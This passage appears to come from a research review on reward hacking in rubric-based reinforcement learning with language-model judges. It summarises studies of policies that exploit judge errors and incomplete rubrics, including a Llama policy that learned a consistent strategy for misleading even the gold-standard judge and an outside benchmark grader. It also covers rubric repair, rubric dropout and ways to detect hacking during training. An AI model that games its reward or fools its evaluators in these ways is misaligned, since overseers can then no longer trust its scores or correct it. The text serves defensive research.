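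Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict which of a judge's errors a policy would exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems, using judges that compared each answer with a reference answer. Before training, they measured how often the policy produced each of 14 kinds of worthless answer and how often the judge accepted it. They multiplied the two rates to get the exposure for each kind.

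Suppose one kind of flawed answer makes up 2% of the policy's answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, while another makes up 1% and the judge accepts it 90% of the time. With 256 answers per step, the first earns about 3.1 rewards per step and the second about 2.3. The policy should exploit the first kind sooner, even though the second would look like the worse flaw in a test of the judge alone.

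The policy exploited a judge's errors in 12 of the 36 main runs. The kind of answer it exploited first had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but had the highest acceptance rate from the judge in only 6. All 12 runs used hard prompts, which the original policy had solved only once or twice in eight attempts.

A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of exploitation. The researchers scored each predictor by how often it ranked an exploited kind of answer above an unexploited one, where guessing scores 0.5. Exposure scored 0.974, while lower judge accuracy scored 0.379. The second figure rests on only four judges, so it doesn't show that accuracy is harmful. But in one direct comparison, the policy exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs on hard prompts, and a judge with 93.3% accuracy in only one of three.

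Lyu and colleagues had to add the worthless answers to the policy's earlier training data, because the original model almost never produced them. In three control runs without this step, the policy did not exploit the judge in 300 steps. The experiment is good evidence about which error a policy exploits first, but not about how often exploitation occurs in ordinary training.

A less accurate judge can also train a better policy for a harmless reason. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), Zhang, Li and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B rate each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of answering yes or no. Its accuracy fell in all four settings, but the trained policies scored higher in seven of eight comparisons, probably because the ratings produced fewer ties. Most of the gains were under 2 points out of 100. *RewardBench 2* (2025) concludes that benchmark accuracy is necessary but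 not sufficient for good training.

Training against a judge doesn't always end in reward hacking. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) used a judge's calibrated probabilities as rewards for Qwen3-1.7B and checked them against an answer key throughout training. The average reward never exceeded the policy's true accuracy. However, each run covered 25,600 answers, a third as many as a run by Lyu and colleagues. The result is encouraging for short training on tasks with known answers, but provides little evidence about long training on medical advice.

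### Judge error and incomplete rubrics

A policy can exploit a rubric reward in two ways. The judge might misapply a criterion. For example, Answer B might mention that some doctors start with 150 mEq but still recommend 780, and a careless judge might mark the dose criterion as met. Or the judge might apply every criterion correctly, but the rubric leaves something out, such as a penalty for irrelevant chemistry.

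A better judge can fix judging errors but not omissions in the rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. To measure judge error, they gave the same answers and rubrics to the training judge and to a panel of three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). To find what the rubrics missed, they had the panel compare answers both with the rubrics and without them.

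### How judge errors grow during training

They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. One run in each subject used GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger model from OpenAI. Every 25 steps, they found the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met. They then calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel judges rejected:

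| Judge in training | Subject | Agreement with the panel before training (%) | New credit that the whole panel rejected (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 39, rising to 65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 63, rising to 75 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 15–21, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 19–28, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with GPT-4o-mini, about two thirds of the policy's apparent progress was false. The starting level of 39% is harder to interpret because the measure includes only verdicts that have just changed from "no" to "yes", and some of those changes are random errors by the judge. Random errors alone wouldn't make the false share rise, so the increase is better evidence of reward hacking.

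The damage also appeared on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the policy's score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, the score reached 31.9% at step 350 and was still 31.6% at step 450. The scores GPT-4o-mini gave during training kept rising throughout, so a developer who watched only the reward would have missed the decline. The gains that Gunjal and colleagues obtained with the same judge might also shrink with longer training.

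Larger policies exploited GPT-4o-mini at a similar rate, though they wrote better answers by the panel's standard. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of false credit again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

On a fixed test labeled by medical experts, the two judges differed by only about 4 points before training. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B scored 80.2 on macro-F1, which averages performance on passes and failures. By the end of training, the amount of false credit they gave differed threefold. The panel's members scored between 79.7 and 80.9, about the same as GPT-OSS-120B, so the panel may have been wrong in some of its disagreements with that judge.

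**Three kinds of error.** The researchers used language models to sort 53,447 cases of false credit by cause. All three causes were about equally common:

- The judge gave full credit for meeting part of a criterion (36%). For example, a criterion might require a dose and a reason, and the answer gives only the dose.
- The judge credited something that the answer only implied (35%). A general warning to be careful, for example, might count as mentioning the risk of rapid correction.
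- The judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one (29%). It might accept the amount for a full correction when the criterion asks for the amount to give in the first four hours.

GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these errors as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions of each kind were nearly the same and hardly changed during training. A developer can therefore look for these errors before training starts, which makes them easier to prevent. Splitting a criterion that contains two requirements should remove many errors of the first kind, and stating the exact dose should help with the third.

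### When the rubric leaves something out

In the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, judge error was fairly low, but the panel's verdict depended on whether it used the rubrics. With them, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without them, it preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. These are the average scores that the panel gave without rubrics, on a scale from 1 to 7:

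| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The cause may be what the rubrics reward. Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts. Criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, carried about 90% of the weight, and criteria that reward it for being correct or for leaving something out carried 9%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share they met of the other group fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

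Such rubrics are easy to write, because an expert can list what a good answer should contain but not every way it might go wrong. The bicarbonate rubric has the same imbalance. All seven criteria reward an answer for including something, even the Pitfall criterion, which gives credit for mentioning a risk.

HealthBench's own rubrics are more balanced, giving 76% of their weight to including something and 22.5% to avoiding faults. When the researchers compared answers to HealthBench questions without using rubrics, the policy's overall score fell only from 4.64 to 4.41. Its completeness again rose, and its conciseness and factual correctness fell, but by less.

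### Whether length bias explains the reversal

The trained model's answers to the medical prompts were nearly three times as long as the original model's (5,778 characters versus 2,086). Lukassen and colleagues found that current judges may penalize padding, so the panel might have rated these answers lower just for being long.

The prompt for judging without a rubric makes this more likely. Under that prompt, judges score conciseness before they give an overall score, and conciseness fell far more than any other quality. They must also count false claims and score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. If one answer makes 30 claims and another makes 10, and a tenth of the claims in each are false, the longer answer has three errors instead of one and should get the lower factual score.

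This seems to be roughly what happened. As answers met more of the criteria for including something, they made more claims and more incorrect claims, but meeting those criteria was almost uncorrelated with the share of claims that were wrong. On HealthBench, answers became only 1.7 times as long and overall quality fell much less, so length probably accounts for a large part of the reversal.

The rubrics were still incomplete. A doctor treating severe acidosis needs the dose quickly, so an answer that triples in length without becoming more accurate is worse, and the rubrics didn't penalize this. It is unclear how much worse the trained model's answers were. Researchers could test this by shortening the answers without changing their claims, or by asking doctors to choose between the original and trained models' answers.

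### Policies that mislead the gold-standard judge

Using a stronger judge to check a weaker one assumes that the stronger judge is hard to mislead. Liu and colleagues tested this assumption with GPT-OSS-120B as the gold standard, meaning that its scores counted as correct. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its scores, then trained policies against those judges and had GPT-OSS-120B grade the results.

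Some of the smaller judges gave a score from 0 to 9 immediately. Others reasoned first, and most of these had learned to imitate GPT-OSS-120B's written reasoning before they had reinforcement learning. The policies were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and training lasted up to 1,200 steps. Nearly all the policies came close to the highest possible score from their own judge. Their scores from the gold-standard judge differed much more. The agreement figures below are Krippendorff's alpha on a fixed test:

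| Smaller judge | Agreement with the gold standard | Policy's gold-standard score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then fell sharply |
| 4B, imitated the reasoning | 0.859 | High at the end |
| 8B, imitated the reasoning | 0.893 | High at the end |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | 0.860 | Failed to stay high |

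The 14B judge agreed with the gold standard more closely than the 4B reasoning judge did, but the policy trained with the 14B judge scored much worse by that standard. Larger judges without reasoning only delayed the fall in the gold-standard score. A penalty for moving too far from the original policy, a common safeguard, didn't prevent the fall either.

Rubrics written by GPT-OSS-120B raised an untrained 14B judge's agreement from 0.417 to 0.609. Once the judge had been trained on the gold standard's scores, the rubrics added much less, and the policy still hacked the reward. The judge used each rubric to give one overall score, so separate verdicts on each criterion might still have helped.

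More reasoning did help by the gold standard's measure. The researchers also trained 8B judges on shorter reasoning from GPT-OSS-120B:

| Reasoning effort | Average tokens of reasoning | Agreement with the gold standard |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 0.799 |
| Medium | 200 | 0.860 |
| High | 982 | 0.893 |

Policies trained against the low-effort judge hacked the reward more severely. The medium-effort judge produced stronger policies, but on average they didn't match those trained with the high-effort judge.

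The researchers inspected about 100 of the Llama policy's answers and found that it had learned a consistent way of misleading the judge instead of doing what users asked. The strategy appeared throughout these answers, which undermined the results' apparently strong support for reasoning judges. The researchers rewrote the prompt for the gold-standard judge, GPT-OSS-120B, several times to warn against the strategy, but it still gave the answers high scores.

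The strategy also worked on a judge that had no part in the training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard v2, where GPT-4.1 compares answers in pairs, the small Llama policy scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 (85.2%) and close to OpenAI's o3 (92.4%). A version trained against a pairwise reasoning judge scored 90.8% on creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, again by misleading the judge. The two Qwen policies trained against pointwise judges scored lower on this benchmark.

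Imitation may explain why the high scores carried over. A judge that learns from GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning can also learn its weaknesses, so a policy that misleads the smaller judge is more likely to mislead GPT-OSS-120B too. The judges trained only with reinforcement learning had less chance to copy those weaknesses, and the policies trained against them misled only those judges. If so, the imitating judges were closer copies of the gold standard but not necessarily more robust.

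Scores from the gold-standard judge rose slowly until about step 700 to 1,000 and then climbed quickly, which suggests that the policies had found the strategy by then. A run of only 500 steps would have missed it. Checking with a second language model would have made the policy look even better, but reading a few dozen answers would have exposed the problem.

### Repairing the reward before training

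A developer can look for a judge's errors before a policy learns to exploit them. One way is to measure exposure, which took Lyu and colleagues only about 5% as many answers as a full training run produces. But after the developer removes the most exposed error, the policy can still exploit another. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of worthless answer by rule, and in three of those runs they correctly predicted which kind the policy would exploit next.

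*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for gaps in the rubric, and distinguishes criteria that the rubric omits from criteria that it states too loosely. A rubric that checks only whether an answer names Paris as the capital of France omits a criterion, because it would give full marks to an answer that also places Paris in Asia. A criterion that asks for "a definition of convergence" without stating what the definition must say is too loose, because a wrong definition can pass.

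The method repeats these steps for up to seven rounds:

1. A language model writes a bad answer that should still meet every criterion.
2. The usual judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another judge confirms that its flaw is serious.
3. A model rewrites the rubric to catch the flaw.
4. The new rubric replaces the old one only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewing model approves the change.

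For the bicarbonate question, an answer that mentions 150 mEq but recommends 780 might lead to a criterion that limits the recommended dose.

On nine sets of paired answers, judging with these rubrics averaged 77.1% accuracy, compared with 74.0% for the best other method and 70.1% for rubrics written directly from the prompt. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the model only described possible flaws instead of writing out the bad answers, and to 72.8% when it wrote ordinary answers without deliberate flaws. The improvement didn't come from longer rubrics, since the average rubric on JudgeBench grew only from 4.4 criteria to 4.7.

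The researchers then trained three small policies with GRPO on 2,000 user prompts. RubricArmor gave the best result on 13 of 15 combinations of policy and benchmark measure, though the size of its lead varied. On AlpacaEval, its length-corrected win rate was 24.3% with Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 22.8% for the best alternative, and 42.4% with Qwen3-4B, compared with 42.2%.

These results show that the rubrics are better, but not that they resist reward hacking. The training experiment measured only the finished policies, and they were graded by GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies also misled. The attacks come from a model that tries a few bad answers per prompt, while a policy in training tries thousands. If the judge that confirms flaws makes a mistake, a bad criterion can enter the rubric.

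Programs can replace some of the judge's verdicts. In the system Yu and colleagues built for questions about images, a language model extracts a value from the answer, and a program compares it with the correct value. The model isn't given the correct value, because it might copy that value instead of extracting the one in the answer. On the bicarbonate question, a model would extract the recommended dose, and a program would reject 780 mEq.

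They found that this design reduced false credit. It also raised the average score on 15 benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points compared with checking final answers alone. That comparison mostly shows extra criteria help on questions that already have checkable answers. For advice or fiction, a program can check only a few of the criteria.

### Changing the reward during training

A fixed rubric gives the policy the same target at every step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) changes the target by leaving out a random part of the rubric each time. It scores all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so the rewards within a GRPO group stay comparable. The criteria are weighted as usual, and at least three always remain.

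Over many steps, the average signal before GRPO's scaling keeps the same direction. But an answer that owes its lead to a single criterion gets a noisier signal than one that is better on many. If f is the share of criteria dropped, w the weight of a criterion and δ an answer's difference from the group's average on that criterion, the variance that dropout adds is

f(1 − f) × sum of w²δ²

Suppose two answers lead their group's average by 4 points. One gets the whole lead from one criterion, and the other gets 1 point from each of four criteria. Dropping half the criteria adds a variance of 0.25 × 16 = 4 for the first answer and 0.25 × 4 = 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less reliable reward than a broad improvement. The researchers treat this as a motivation for the method, not a proven explanation of its effect.

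They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the answers on other benchmarks. These are Sonnet's average scores late in training, between steps 400 and 600, in percent:

| Policy size | Medicine: full rubric | Medicine: 30% dropped | Medicine: 50% dropped | Science: full rubric | Science: 30% dropped | Science: 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
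| 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

Dropping 30–50% of the criteria usually helped. In a further test with the 8B model in medicine, dropping 60% gave a score of 27.7%, slightly below the score with the full rubric, perhaps because too few criteria remained.

The gains in medicine are uncertain because the researchers trained most versions only once. When they trained the 4B medical version twice with 50% dropout, one run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, which is about the same as with the full rubric. That 3.1-point difference is larger than any medical gain in the table. The 8B model's gains of 6 to 7 points in science are more convincing.

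Dropout slows reward hacking but doesn't stop it. In science, the 8B policy's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. The full-rubric run peaked at 67.5%, above the 57.4% that the dropout run averaged later. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would therefore have helped more than dropout, but the developer would have needed a way to tell when it had peaked.

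The method can also drop the most important criteria. If it left out the bicarbonate criteria about the safe dose, the reason for partial correction and the risk of correcting too fast, Answer B would score 0.89 and Answer A 0.11 on that step. Keeping critical criteria at every step would be a sensible change. The researchers mention this as a possible extension but did not test it.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout because one copy often remains. If two criteria reward the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped a quarter of the time. Block Dropout groups criteria with similar wording and drops them together, so both are dropped half the time. In the bicarbonate rubric, the criteria about the formula and its steps might form such a group. Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than ordinary dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes.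 The 2.8-point gain is measured against the weaker of the two 4B medical runs.

Developers can also update the judge as the policy changes. *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) trains the rubric-writing model alongside the policy. Compared with fixed rubrics from a 235-billion-parameter model, this raised scores by 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 9.2 on Arena-Hard v2, but only 4.0 on WildBench and 3.4 on WritingBench. GPT-4.1 graded these answers, and the gains held with a second judge. That agreement is weak evidence that the answers improved, because a policy could learn to produce answers that language models in general overrate.

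### Detecting reward hacking while it happens

Grading a sample of answers with a stronger judge every 20 steps can show when to stop training, as it did in the dropout experiments. Sonnet costs about twenty times as much per token as GPT-4o-mini, so it is more affordable for occasional checks than for every reward.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second judge. They give the policy the rubric and have it write answers, then measure how probable the policy finds those answers with and without the rubric in its prompt:

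gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap usually starts below zero and moves toward zero as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them. In all four of the paper's main runs, it came closest to zero within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the gap then stalled or widened again, although the judge's scores kept rising. Tracking the gap takes little compute and can detect judge error, but it can't show that a rubric is incomplete, because the gap measures only how well the policy has learned the rubric used in training.

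Researchers who want to test a detection method need to know when reward hacking began. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, arranged this by adding a known bias to the judge:

reward = ordinary judge's score + 0.5 × bonus

The bonus is 1 if the answer has a chosen feature, such as particular words, a set format or self-praise, and 0 otherwise. With Qwen3-4B, the policy exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of bias and task tested. Hacking began between steps 68 and 478. It began sooner when good answers already tended to have the feature, because ordinary training then also made the feature more common.

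The harm was clearest when the judge rewarded self-praise on medical questions. The policy scored 36.1% on HealthBench, compared with 42.8% before training and 47.4% after training without that bonus.

They then built an agent that reads the training logs without knowing about the bonus. It compares early and late answers, guesses what has changed, counts how often the change appears and narrows down when it began. The best version detected hacking in all six runs. Its estimate of when the hacking began was within 16 steps of the reference point in five runs and 82 steps late in the sixth. Two simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the hacking in three of the six runs.

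All six runs involved reward hacking, so they can't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. Each run also had only one added bias, and the agent doesn't suggest a repair. Its advantage over a second judge is that it looks for changes in the answers over time instead of relying on their scores. A policy that suddenly starts answering most prompts the same way should attract attention even if every judge approves of its answers.
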